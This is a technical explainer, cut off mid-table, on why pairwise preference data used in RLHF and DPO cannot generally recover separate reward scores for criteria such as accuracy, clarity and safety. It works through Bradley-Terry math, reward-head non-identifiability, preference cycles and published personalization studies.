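# Why pairwise preference data struggles to support several independent reward signals at once

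## How comparisons train a model, and what several criteria would require

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of documents. This gives it knowledge and fluency but does not teach it which of many possible answers a user would want. Developers therefore add a later stage of preference learning, in which they collect judgments from people or other AI systems about which of the model's responses are better, and train it to produce more of the better kind. This stage is commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Each judgment is usually a pairwise preference, or comparison, which records that a judge preferred one of two responses to the same prompt.

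The standard method derives one score per response from pairwise comparisons. Developers often want several scores, because a response can be accurate but dangerous, or safe but useless. Whether comparisons can supply several scores depends on how the method derives a single score, and on how the judge chose when each response was better in a different respect.

### Collecting comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs on comparisons. A contractor watched two clips of one or two seconds each and marked one as better, the two as equal, or the pair as impossible to compare. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applies the procedure to text in three steps. First, people choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit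 post. Next, a reward model, which gives a response a numerical score, learns to predict those choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy, the language model that writes the summaries, to earn high scores.

Later teams collected more comparisons. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had each contractor rank four to nine responses and split every ranking into all its pairs, so nine responses gave 36 comparisons. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta gathered about 1.4 million comparisons of its own. Some interfaces also record how strong a preference is. An early one at Anthropic used an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF that almost everyone reduces such answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

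Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips rather than score them, mainly because they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores. To score consistently, a person has to apply the same standard to hundreds of items, which comparing two at a time avoids. They also tested the learning step separately by fitting one reward model to comparisons and another to the true total reward of each clip. Comparisons worked much better on the simulated robots, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that a network had trouble predicting them. On the Atari games, where the team had clipped the rewards to little more than their sign, neither form was consistently better. The numbers in this test came from the simulator rather than people, so it shows little about how well human ratings would have worked. The team based its case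 against human ratings on its experience with the people doing the labeling.

### One score from many comparisons

To get from choices to scores, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which the mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized in 1952. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the responses and $r$ for the score. The chance that a judge prefers $y_1$ is then the logistic function of the difference between the scores:

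$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Chess ratings work on the same principle.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) spells out what the formula assumes about judges. Each response has one fixed true value. Each judge adds a personal bias to each response's value and picks the response with the higher total. Across judges, the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, all the randomness comes from which judge makes the comparison, and the formula doesn't allow for a response that has three values instead of one.

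Training adjusts the scores so that the choices in the data become probable. With $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss on a single comparison is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose a reward model gives the preferred response 1.0 and the rejected one 2.0. The gap is −1, so the model's predicted chance of the judge's choice is 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. The slope of the loss is −0.73 for the preferred score and +0.73 for the rejected score, where 0.73 is 1 minus the predicted chance. A gradient step of size 1 moves each score against its slope, to 1.73 and 1.27. The gap is now 0.46, the predicted chance 0.61 and the loss 0.49. A second step would move each score by only 0.39, because the predicted chance is closer to 1.

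If the two scores had started at 101 and 102 instead, every other figure in the calculation would be the same, because the formula uses only the gap between them. The added constant can even differ between prompts. Adding 100 to all scores for one prompt and subtracting 7 from all scores for another leaves the model's predicted choices unchanged. The gradient step didn't change the overall level either, since it raised one score by as much as it lowered the other and their sum stayed at 3. Comparisons within a prompt therefore provide information about the gaps between scores but not about their level, and a score of 1.73 does not by itself mean that a response is good. Developers have to set the level by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the responses their contractors had written averaged zero.

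In a real reward model, a network outputs the scores, and a gradient step changes the network's weights, so the scores of other responses move too. The method depends on this because, as Sun and colleagues point out, a typical dataset compares each response only once, which is far too little to estimate a separate score for each. The network has to infer scores from features of the text instead. (Public leaderboards that rank whole language models have far more comparisons to work with. One of them had 130 models with over 26,000 contests each.) *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual construction, which adds one linear layer, called a reward head, on top of a language model to output a single number.

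With the reward model in place, developers train the policy to raise its expected score, minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the policy as it stood before this stage. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the separate reward model is dispensable. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the policy $\pi$ on the comparisons directly, with the loss

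$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The optimal policy under the penalized objective satisfies $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. When this expression replaces the score in the Bradley-Terry formula, the prompt term cancels because it is the same for both responses. The resulting loss contains only the probabilities of the two language models.

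DPO thus saves a step but keeps the assumption. Each response still has one score, which now sits inside the policy.

### More than one criterion

A criterion is one respect in which a judge may assess a response, such as accuracy or safety. Most comparisons are overall comparisons, in which the judge picks the better response as a whole without naming a criterion. Several criteria can still affect that choice. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors, for example, had to consider whether a response was helpful, truthful and harmless, and these criteria could conflict when a user asked for something dangerous. The team put helpfulness first when it gathered training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first when it evaluated the finished model. The same pair of responses could therefore get opposite verdicts in the two phases, and the recorded verdicts alone would not show why.

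In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmfulness. For the first group, workers picked the more helpful response. For the second, they tried to provoke the model into bad behavior and picked the more harmful response. Reward models trained mainly on one group did much worse than chance on the other, which suggests that the two criteria conflict. A reward model trained on both groups did well on both, and larger models did better. A single score can therefore sometimes serve two criteria, but a developer cannot tell from a low score whether the response was unhelpful or harmful. For *Llama 2*, Meta trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Putting several reward heads on one shared network needs less computation, because a single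 pass over a response gives several scores.

Commonly used reinforcement learning methods maximize a single number, so several scores must first be combined into one. This step is called scalarization, and the most common method is a weighted sum. Pareto optimality is a weaker notion of "best" that needs no weights. A response is Pareto optimal within a set if no other response in the set is better on one criterion and at least as good on all the rest.

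### Three responses and three kinds of judge

Suppose we know the true scores of three responses to one prompt on accuracy, clarity and safety, in that order. Response A scores (3,2,1), B scores (2,1,3) and C scores (1,3,2). All three are Pareto optimal. A fourth response at (2,1,2) would not be, because B equals it on accuracy and clarity and beats it on safety. Any two of A, B and C form a conflicting pair, in which each response is better than the other on at least one criterion. A judge who has to name a winner can settle the conflict in at least three ways.

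The judge may apply a fixed weighted sum. With weights of 0.5 for accuracy, 0.3 for clarity and 0.2 for safety, A totals 2.3, B totals 1.9 and C totals 1.8. If the judge's errors follow the logistic curve, the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, and what training recovers is the total. (With equal weights all three responses total the same, and every comparison is a coin toss.)

The judge may instead choose the response that wins on more criteria. With three responses, A might beat B on accuracy and clarity, B might beat C on accuracy and safety, and C might beat A on clarity and safety. These preferences form a cycle, which a model that assigns one score per response cannot reproduce.

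Finally, the judge may decide by whichever criterion comes to mind. They might notice a factual error in one comparison and a clumsy paragraph in the next. If accuracy comes to mind 50% of the time, clarity 30% and safety 20%, then A beats B whenever the criterion is accuracy or clarity, which is 80% of the time.

The table shows how often the first response of each pair would win. The numbers 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are weights in the top row and probabilities in the bottom row.

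| How the judge decides | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, with logistic error | 60% | 52% | 62% |
| Majority of criteria | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| One criterion at random | 80% | 70% | 50% |

So the same nine true scores give three different sets of data. Only the first judge, which uses a weighted sum, takes the size of a difference into account. If A's accuracy rises from 3 to 10, that judge prefers A to B 98% of the time, while the other two rows do not change. A developer who has only the comparisons does not know which kind of judge produced them, and collecting more overall comparisons does not, in general, make it possible to determine the separate scores.

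### Several criteria or several judges

Disagreement in preference data can also arise between judges who each have a settled view, and this is easy to confuse with a single judge having several criteria. Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. We can't tell from that figure alone how much of the disagreement came from carelessness, how much from different values, and how much from attention to different features of the same text.

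Much of the theory concerns judges. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys work that treats preference learning as a kind of election, and defines the win rate of one response over another as the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers the first. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a broader definition that also covers criteria. It uses the term "hidden context", written $z$, for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input. The win rate of $a$ over $b$ is then the probability, over random draws of $z$, that $a$ has the higher value in that context, with ties counting half. The mathematics is the same whether $z$ stands for a person or a criterion.

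Their example with people is a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. Training on their pooled preferences makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which seriously harms the minority who need it. The example with criteria uses A, B and C again. If three judges each do a third of the comparing, and one cares only about accuracy, one only about clarity and one only about safety, A beats B two times in three. A single judge who focuses on each criterion a third of the time produces the same rate. The win rates also match for the other pairs, so a theorem about the three judges applies to the single judge too.

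The translation from voters to criteria works only because each comparison behaves as if one randomly drawn criterion had decided it. A judge who uses a weighted sum breaks this condition because every verdict depends on all the criteria at once, so no share of the verdicts can be attributed to accuracy. A judge who counts how many criteria each response wins on also breaks it, because the verdict on a given pair never varies as it would under a random draw. Results that depend only on win rates apply to any judge, but a result in which a win rate represents a share of voters applies to shares of criteria only if the random draw fairly describes how the judging was done.

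Sometimes a single criterion does decide each comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Anthropic's published data pools comparisons on helpfulness with comparisons on harmlessness, so each record was decided by one or the other. Which criterion applies to a record is not quite random, however. The harmlessness records came from conversations in which workers were trying to provoke harm, so a reader can often tell from the prompt which criterion was used.

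The two cases also differ in practice. A dataset can record who made each comparison, but a judge may be unable to say which criterion decided it. A developer may reasonably give safety double weight, but giving one person's opinion double weight is a different kind of decision and needs a different justification.

### What separate scores would have to do

For response A, a working set of separate reward signals would return something like (3,2,1) instead of a single total. The accuracy score would have to measure accuracy specifically, so it should rise if an editor corrects only a false date in A and stay the same if the editor improves only the prose. A score that just tracks what judges like will still pass many tests of accuracy, because judges often like accurate responses.

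The scores would also have to move separately. Criteria are independent, in the sense used here, if a response can improve on one without improving on the others, and the scores have to reflect such a change. Independent criteria can still be statistically correlated. Careful writers tend to be both accurate and clear, so correct scores for accuracy and clarity would rise and fall together over most responses.

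Finally, a developer would need to weigh the scores against each other, and the free constant in the Bradley-Terry model limits how they can do this. If each reward head learns from its own comparisons, each has its own arbitrary constant for every prompt. These constants don't change how a weighted sum ranks responses to the same prompt, because they add the same amount to every response's total, although the weights mean little until the scores share a unit. But the constants do affect rules that depend on the level of each score, such as rejecting every response with a safety score below 2 or ranking responses by their worst score. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt never supply that level.

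## What overall comparisons reveal about separate criteria

A developer who wants separate scores but has only overall comparisons could put two reward heads on one network, one intended for accuracy and the other for clarity, and apply the usual loss to their sum. After training, the sum will predict the judges' choices about as well as a single score would, but the heads will not measure accuracy and clarity.

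### Two heads and one total

Responses A and B from the earlier example score (3,2) and (2,1) on accuracy and clarity. If both criteria count equally, the totals are 5 and 3. Heads that score A (5,0) give it the same total as heads that score it (3,2), so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts the same choices from both. Heads that score A (0,5) fit just as well, although they rank A below B on accuracy.

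The same trade works for all responses at once. Write $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the scores from the two heads, and let $g$ be any function of the prompt and the response. Then

$$(s_1 + g) + (s_2 - g) = s_1 + s_2$$

Each response's total stays the same, so the predictions and the loss do too. But $g$ can differ between responses to the same prompt, so it can change their order on each criterion, whereas the free constant in the ordinary Bradley-Terry model leaves their order intact. Overall comparisons therefore do not determine even the order of the responses on either criterion.

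Training still has to end at some particular pair of heads. If the heads are linear, we can work out which pair. Let $h(x,y)$ be the features that the shared network computes for a response, and let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the weights of the two heads. For one comparison, write $\Delta = h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)$ for the difference in features between the preferred and the rejected response, and $p$ for the predicted chance of the judge's choice. The loss and its gradients are

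$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big((w_1 + w_2)\cdot\Delta\big), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_1} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_2} = -(1-p)\,\Delta$$

A gradient step adds the same vector to both heads, so the difference $w_1 - w_2$ does not change. For example, with two features, heads $w_1 = (0.4, 0.1)$ and $w_2 = (0.1, 0.3)$, and a comparison with $\Delta = (1, -1)$, the total gap is 0.1 and $p$ is 0.525. A step of size 1 then adds $(0.475, -0.475)$ to each head, moving them to $(0.875, -0.375)$ and $(0.575, -0.175)$. Their difference is $(0.3, -0.2)$ both before and after the step.

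Both heads also receive the same update at every later step, even if the shared network is also being trained, because they take the same features as input. Any difference between the final weights of the "accuracy" head and the "clarity" head therefore comes from their random initialization.

Developers often add weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step. With step size $\eta$ and decay rate $\lambda$, the difference between the heads shrinks by a factor of $1 - \eta\lambda$ per step. If $\eta\lambda$ is 0.001, less than 1% of the difference remains after 5,000 steps. The heads become copies of each other, and each gives half the total.

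Fixed unequal weights do not help either. If the total is $0.5 s_1 + 0.3 s_2$, the two gradients are 0.5 and 0.3 times the same vector, and under weight decay the first head ends up as 5/3 times the second. Heads with several layers can end up different because their gradients pass through different weights. But the argument with $g$ still applies, so a second run with a different random seed may divide the total differently and fit the data equally well. If a developer instead trains each head separately on the same comparisons, each head learns the total.

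### What a win rate leaves open

Unlimited overall comparisons of two responses are enough to determine the win rate. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that such comparisons reveal nothing more about the disagreement behind the win rate if annotators must pick one response and the data do not record who made each choice. In their model, each annotator has a stable type, and each type has a leaning on a given pair, which is the chance of favoring the first response minus the chance of favoring the second. If the average leaning is $\mu$, the first response's win rate is $(1+\mu)/2$. The variance of the leanings, $\tau$, measures persistent disagreement between annotators. A win rate of 50% can occur when every annotator chooses at random with equal probability ($\tau = 0$) or when half always favor the first response and half always favor the second ($\tau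 = 1$).

Having the same annotator judge a pair twice distinguishes these cases. Saravanan and colleagues show that $\tau/2$ equals the rate at which two different annotators disagree minus the rate at which one annotator disagrees with their own earlier answer.

Repeated judgments help less with criteria than with people. As in the earlier example, a population split evenly among judges of accuracy, clarity and safety produces the same win rates as one where everybody picks one of these criteria at random for each comparison. In both, two randomly drawn annotators disagree about A and B 4/9 of the time. In the evenly split population nobody contradicts themselves, so $\tau$ is 8/9. When everybody picks at random, each annotator also contradicts themselves 4/9 of the time, so $\tau$ is 0. The three criteria matter equally in both populations, but repeated judgments reveal them only when annotators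 weigh them differently. Even then, $\tau$ measures how much annotators disagree, not which criterion caused the disagreement.

### Judges with different weights

If the data record who made each comparison, differences between judges can provide information that is lost by pooling their comparisons. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal response to a casual one and another who prefers the reverse. A single reward model trained on both users' preferences scores the two responses roughly equally.

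Suppose the first response in a pair is better by 2 on accuracy and worse by 1 on clarity. Judge P gives accuracy a weight of 0.8 and clarity 0.2, so P's total gap is 1.4. Judge Q uses weights of 0.3 and 0.7, which makes Q's total gap −0.1. With logistic error and many repetitions, P picks the first response 80% of the time and Q 48% of the time, and a developer can work back from these rates to the two gaps. If the developer also knows the weights, the unknown gaps $a$ on accuracy and $c$ on clarity satisfy

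$$0.8a + 0.2c = 1.4, \qquad 0.3a + 0.7c = -0.1$$

The only solution is $a = 2$ and $c = -1$. We can find it because the judges' weights differ; two judges with identical weights would have given the same equation twice. The relative weights of the criteria we want to separate must also vary. If every judge gives clarity exactly half the weight of accuracy, the two criteria always appear in the same combination, and no number of judges will separate them.

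Usually the developer knows neither the weights nor the scores. Put the judges' weights in a matrix $W$, with one row per judge, and the gaps on each criterion in a matrix $S$, with one column per pair of responses. The judges' total gaps are then $WS$. For any invertible matrix $R$,

$$WS = (WR^{-1})(RS)$$

so the weights $WR^{-1}$ and the components $RS$ fit the data exactly as well as the true ones. In the example, $R$ could be $W$ itself. The two components would then be "what P likes", with a gap of 1.4, and "what Q likes", with a gap of −0.1. P's weights become (1,0) and Q's (0,1). Every prediction for every pair is the same as before, and neither component is accuracy or clarity.

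In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem when their training produced very large weights, so they added a penalty on the squared size of each user's weights. The penalty makes training more stable, but it cannot select the right components because rotating the components and weights together changes neither the fit nor the penalty. For instance, rotating accuracy and clarity by 45 degrees gives one component that rewards both and another that rewards accuracy at the expense of clarity.

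*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) requires each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to one. This excludes many choices of $R$, but still allows "what P likes" and "what Q likes" as components, since (1,0) and (0,1) are valid weights. The constraint also affects how many components the model needs, so the number of components is not a count of criteria. When one user likes exactly what another dislikes, a model with signed weights can describe both users with one component, while LoRe needs that component and its negative.

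A common way to name a component is to measure its cosine with a direction for some concept, such as safety, where 1 means that the two directions coincide and 0 that they are at right angles. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* that a suitable $R$ can give that cosine any value without changing a single prediction. They interpret only the reward direction that the population shares and the complete reward direction of each user, because $R$ changes neither.

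Weights can also vary with the prompt. Safety should count for more in a question about explosives than in one about poetry. This variation is harder to use than variation between judges. Two judges with different weights can assess the same pair, which gives the developer two equations for the same two unknowns, but each pair belongs to only one prompt. The developer therefore has to assume that each head computes its score from the features in the same way for all prompts. Even under that assumption, the heads and the weights can mix through $R$.

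A mixture model is one option when nobody recorded which judge made a comparison or which criterion they used. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, define it as an average of several Bradley-Terry models, each with its own scores and its own share of the comparisons. The choices of the judge who decides by whichever criterion comes to mind fit this model if we add logistic error within each criterion. The argument with $g$ does not apply because the model averages probabilities instead of adding scores, so separate scores might be recoverable in principle.

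With two types and $n$ responses to one prompt, there are $2n-1$ unknowns to recover from $n(n-1)/2$ win rates. Three responses give 5 unknowns and 3 win rates, and the win rates outnumber the unknowns only when there are at least five responses. A typical preference dataset has one comparison per response. Even having enough win rates does not guarantee a unique solution. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) uses a weaker standard, "generic identifiability", which allows recovery to fail for a set of scores so small that a random draw would almost surely miss it. Fang and colleagues call these mixtures notoriously difficult to analyze. Even a successful recovery would leave the types unlabeled.

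### Looking for the variation in real data

The case for using differences between judges depends on real judges differing in ways a model can detect. Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe predicted 71% of held-out choices on PRISM, a dataset of judgments by 1,500 people from 75 countries, against 62.5% for a single Bradley-Terry score. But when Eldagla and colleagues tried to replicate such results, they found that LoRe's published code stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected response as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could pick the winner by its punctuation. Correcting this lowered held-out accuracy in their replication from about 98% to about 59%. According to Eldagla and colleagues, correspondence with the LoRe team indicates that the fault had affected the published figures.

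Their own method, Reward Basis Decomposition, splits each user's weights into a part that all users share and a personal deviation. They tested it on 200 users of Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries, with a median of 225 comparisons per user. It predicted 67% of held-out choices, compared with 64% for the pretrained reward model they started from. To measure how much the personal part contributed, they set every deviation to zero, which changed accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, well within the noise. For 60 new users, personal weights fitted to between 5 and 50 comparisons never did better than the shared weights. They found no reliable benefit on PRISM either.

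The method can find personal differences when they are large. Eldagla and colleagues built 60 artificial users with known and often opposed tastes. In one test, a single shared direction predicted 52% of choices, while each user's own fitted direction predicted 91%. They also planted two opposed preferences in the real PRISM features, which raised accuracy from 54% to 83%. So PRISM has enough comparisons per user to reveal a signal of that strength, though weaker or differently encoded preferences could have gone undetected. Even among the artificial users, roughly half of the fitted directions were closer to another user's true taste than to that of the user they were fitted to.

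Shenfeld and colleagues had more success, but much of their data was synthetic. Their method needs several users to judge the same pairs, and the original PRISM data lack that overlap, so they used language models to simulate 50 users per prompt. For another dataset they simulated 84 users, each with two traits drawn from seven attributes such as length and formality. They then showed GPT-4 the responses that scored highest and lowest on each component and asked it to label the component. Some labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", matched attributes they had assigned to the simulated users, but they could check this only because they knew the attributes in advance.

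They also tested the components from this second dataset on 28 volunteers. After making 15 comparisons each, the volunteers preferred personalized answers to GPT-4o's standard ones 67% of the time. The study did not include answers tuned to one common set of weights, so some of the improvement may have come from tastes that all the volunteers shared. Personalization also needs only an accurate total for each user. That total is the same under every choice of $R$, so good personalization is not evidence that any component measures a criterion.

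### Principal components as reward heads

In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) try to extract several criteria from comparisons that carry no user labels. Their Decomposed Reward Models start from a frozen language model or reward model, which turns each response into a few thousand features. For each comparison, they subtract the rejected response's features from the chosen one's. Principal component analysis then finds the direction in which these differences vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary next most, and so on. Each direction becomes a linear reward head. Because the analysis does not determine which end of a direction is the good one, they use 50 directions and their opposites, for 100 heads.

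The heads are adapted to a new user or criterion by measuring each head's loss on a few labeled comparisons. Each head gets a weight proportional to $e^{-\text{loss}}$, so heads that predict the labels well count for more.

The components came from 550,000 comparisons, some labeled by people and some by GPT models. Luo and colleagues tested the heads on two benchmarks. RPR groups comparisons by criteria such as humor and scientific rigor, and RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning. They used 5 labeled comparisons per criterion on RPR and 15 per category on RewardBench. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method predicted correctly, using features from two existing reward models.

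| Heads | RPR, Gemma 2B | RPR, Llama 3 8B | RewardBench, Gemma 2B | RewardBench, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trained head | 71.4 | 84.4 | 73.3 | 87.1 |
| Several trained heads | 72.1 | 83.2 | 74.0 | 87.3 |
| Random heads, uniform | 84.8 | 82.3 | 78.7 | 85.7 |
| Random heads, Gaussian | 77.1 | 87.5 | 78.6 | 86.8 |
| Principal components | 90.0 | 93.1 | 81.4 | 88.5 |

Principal components have the best average in every column. The largest gains came on criteria where the single head was weak. With Gemma 2B, accuracy on humor rose from 69% to 97.5%, and on user-friendliness from 51% to 79%. The method also worked with features from an instruction-tuned Gemma 9B that was not a reward model, where it scored 83.0% on RewardBench and 79.6% on RPR, against 75.9% and 74.6% for one trained head. (Luo and colleagues describe these gains as 7.8% and 26%, but those figures match the gains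 over random heads.)

However, the single head is a weak baseline because it never used the labeled examples. The random heads did, and with Gemma 2B on RPR they achieved 31% to 72% of the improvement, depending on how Luo and colleagues drew the random weights. A large part of the improvement there came from having five labels that identify the criterion. The rest is evidence that principal components are a better set of heads to choose from than random directions.

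The several trained heads barely improved on the single one, although they also had access to the labels. Their accuracy varied by 0.000 across 20 samples of labeled examples. One would expect this if heads trained on the same overall comparisons had learned nearly the same score, since reweighting nearly identical scores changes almost nothing.

### Whether the components are human criteria

The analysis by Luo and colleagues makes little use of what people preferred, although they say that their heads capture distinct and interpretable human preferences. Let $z$ be the difference in features between the chosen and the rejected response. Principal components come from the average of $zz^\top$, which stays the same if the chosen and rejected responses in any pair are swapped, because $(-z)(-z)^\top = zz^\top$. The labels affect the result only when the analysis subtracts the mean difference.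 The components are therefore mostly directions in which the compared responses differ, whether or not any judge cared about the difference.

Luo and colleagues do offer a derivation that links the components to preference learning, and they call the link approximate. They assume that the differences have a mean of zero, subtract a penalty $\lambda\lVert w \rVert^2$ from the training objective, and approximate its gradient for small scores. Setting the gradient to zero gives

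$$c\,\Sigma w = 2\lambda w, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[zz^\top]$$

This resembles the equation for a principal component, but the derivation leaves the constant $c$ unspecified. For small $t$, $1-\sigma(t)$ is approximately $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{t}{4}$, so $c$ is $-\tfrac14$ and the equation becomes $\Sigma w = -8\lambda w$. A covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the only solution is $w = 0$. This follows from the assumption of a zero mean, because a linear head learns from the average difference between chosen and rejected responses. If that average is zero, the best head under this objective gives every response the same score. The derivation gives no reason to expect principal components to be preferences, so the case for them rests on the experiments.

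The method also forces its directions to be at right angles, but a network may represent two criteria along similar directions. Suppose accuracy lies along a direction $u$ and clarity along a direction $v$, both of length 1, with a cosine of 0.8 between them. Let responses differ on the two criteria by independent amounts, each with a variance of 1. Then $\Sigma = uu^\top + vv^\top$, and its principal components point along $u + v$, with a variance of 1.8, and $u - v$, with a variance of 0.2. The first component rewards both criteria and the second rewards accuracy but penalizes clarity, even though the two criteria varied independently. The analysis would have returned $u$ and $v$ only if they had been at right angles and had different variances.

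Measured directions can overlap even more. Eldagla and colleagues had a language model write pairs of responses that differed in one named concept, and used the average difference in features as the direction for that concept. The directions for "safety" and "values" had a cosine of 0.98. The directions for eleven concepts spanned the equivalent of about 3.5 independent directions.

The best evidence for Luo and colleagues' claim is that individual heads predict particular criteria very well. One head built on Gemma 2B predicted 96% of the humor comparisons, compared with 69% for the trained head. They picked the best of 100 heads on the test data, which inflates such figures, but with about 80 comparisons per criterion, the best of 100 heads guessing at random would reach only about 64%. So this head does contain real information about humor. It also tied for best on user-friendliness, and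 another head was best on both storytelling and linguistic creativity. A head that predicts two criteria may track something they share, and these results do not show whether its score would stay the same if an editor made a response funnier without making it friendlier. Luo and colleagues did not examine every head by hand, and they warn that the method does not control what each one means.

### What would fix the meaning of a component

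With $K$ components, the matrix $R$ has $K^2$ free entries, which is nine for three components and 64 for eight. Determining them requires information beyond the overall comparisons. One option is to use $K$ judges with known weights, which leave only one possible $R$ if no judge's weights are a linear combination of the others'. A developer can ask a judge to consider accuracy alone, which sets that judge's weights to (1,0,0). Collecting separate labels for each criterion fixes the weights in the same way for whole datasets.

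Another option is to start with known scores and learn only the weights. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) describes a method that begins with several existing reward models and one expert language model tuned to each. It estimates how much each reward matters to a person from their choices and the scores of the responses they compared. It then blends the experts in those proportions. The comparisons do not have to establish what the rewards mean, because the reward models already define them. But if the "accuracy" model measures length, the method will estimate how much the person values length and label it accuracy.

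Known features can serve the same purpose. *One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022) studies items with $d$ known features. Each user has an ideal point in the space of features and prefers whichever item is closer to it, and all users share one measure of distance. In the easiest case, which the paper considers first, each answer gives the exact difference between two squared distances. Recovering the shared measure and the ideal points of $K$ users then takes at least $d(d+1)/2 + dK$ answers and $d(d+1)/2 + d + 1$ items. For three features and three users, that is 15 answers and ten items, or five answers per user, whereas a single user alone would have to give nine.

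Recovery can still fail if the items are badly chosen. In one of their examples, each user's ideal point is equally far from every item, so the answers contain no information. Real answers also show only which of two items is closer to the ideal point, and sometimes wrongly, so recovery from them requires further assumptions about how people respond. When recovery succeeds, an ideal point has a clear meaning only if the features do. The 512th feature of a neural network is harder to interpret than a coordinate labeled "reading level".

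An easier way to interpret a component is to use contrasting text, in which two responses differ on one criterion and agree on the rest. A developer can check whether the component responds to the intended change and not to others. But the result depends on the source of the text. Eldagla and colleagues gave two language models identical prompts for six concepts and compared the resulting directions. The cosine between the two models' directions was 0.95 for creativity, 0.76 for confidence, and −0.25 for repetition, although both models had written correct examples of repetition. As a result, a component can appear to reward repetition when tested on one model's examples and to penalize it when tested on the other's.

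## Why one score cannot always fit judgments on several criteria

A single score per response can fit overall comparisons exactly if the judge adds up the criteria with fixed weights and the probability of preferring one response to another is a logistic function of the difference between their totals. Judges who decide in other ways can produce win rates that no single score reproduces, however many comparisons a developer collects. The simplest example is a preference cycle, in which response A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

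### A cycle from three criteria

Responses A, B and C from the earlier example score (3,2,1), (2,1,3) and (1,3,2) on accuracy, clarity and safety. A judge who prefers the response that scores higher on most criteria will choose A over B, B over C and C over A. To match these choices, a single overall score would have to be higher for A than for B, higher for B than for C, and higher for C than for A, which is impossible.

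A judge who uses a fixed weighted sum produces no such cycle, because each response has one total. If A's total exceeds B's and B's exceeds C's, A's must exceed C's. With equal weights, all three responses total 6, so they tie. Errors can make a few recorded choices look cyclic, but the underlying win rates never form a cycle.

Now suppose that one criterion decides each comparison, with all three equally likely. Each response then beats the next one in the cycle 2/3 of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores equals the log-odds of the win rate, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is $\log 2$ for each of these pairs. The three gaps would have to add up to $3\log 2$, or about 2.08. But score differences around a cycle always cancel:

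$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0$$

A single score fits these preferences best when it rates all three responses equally, which predicts 1/2 for every pair. The loss is convex and treats the three responses alike, so unequal scores can only make the fit worse. With equal scores, the expected loss is 0.6931 nats (units of loss under natural logarithms) per comparison. A model that predicted 2/3 would have a loss of 0.6365. The difference of about 0.057 nats remains even with unlimited data. For the judge who always follows the majority of criteria, the difference is the full 0.693 nats.

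### Misfit without a cycle

When one randomly drawn criterion decides each comparison, a majority cycle requires at least three criteria. If any criterion decides more than half of the comparisons, the majority follows that criterion's order, but a single score can still fail to fit. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) gives the general condition for a fit, that the strengths of preference must add up to zero around every set of three items. Preferences can violate this condition and still put the items in a consistent order.

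One example is the judge from the earlier table who decides by accuracy 50% of the time, clarity 30% and safety 20%. The next table compares this judge's win rates with those predicted by the best single score, assuming each pair appears equally often in the data.

| Pair | Judge's win rate | Best single score |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 63% |
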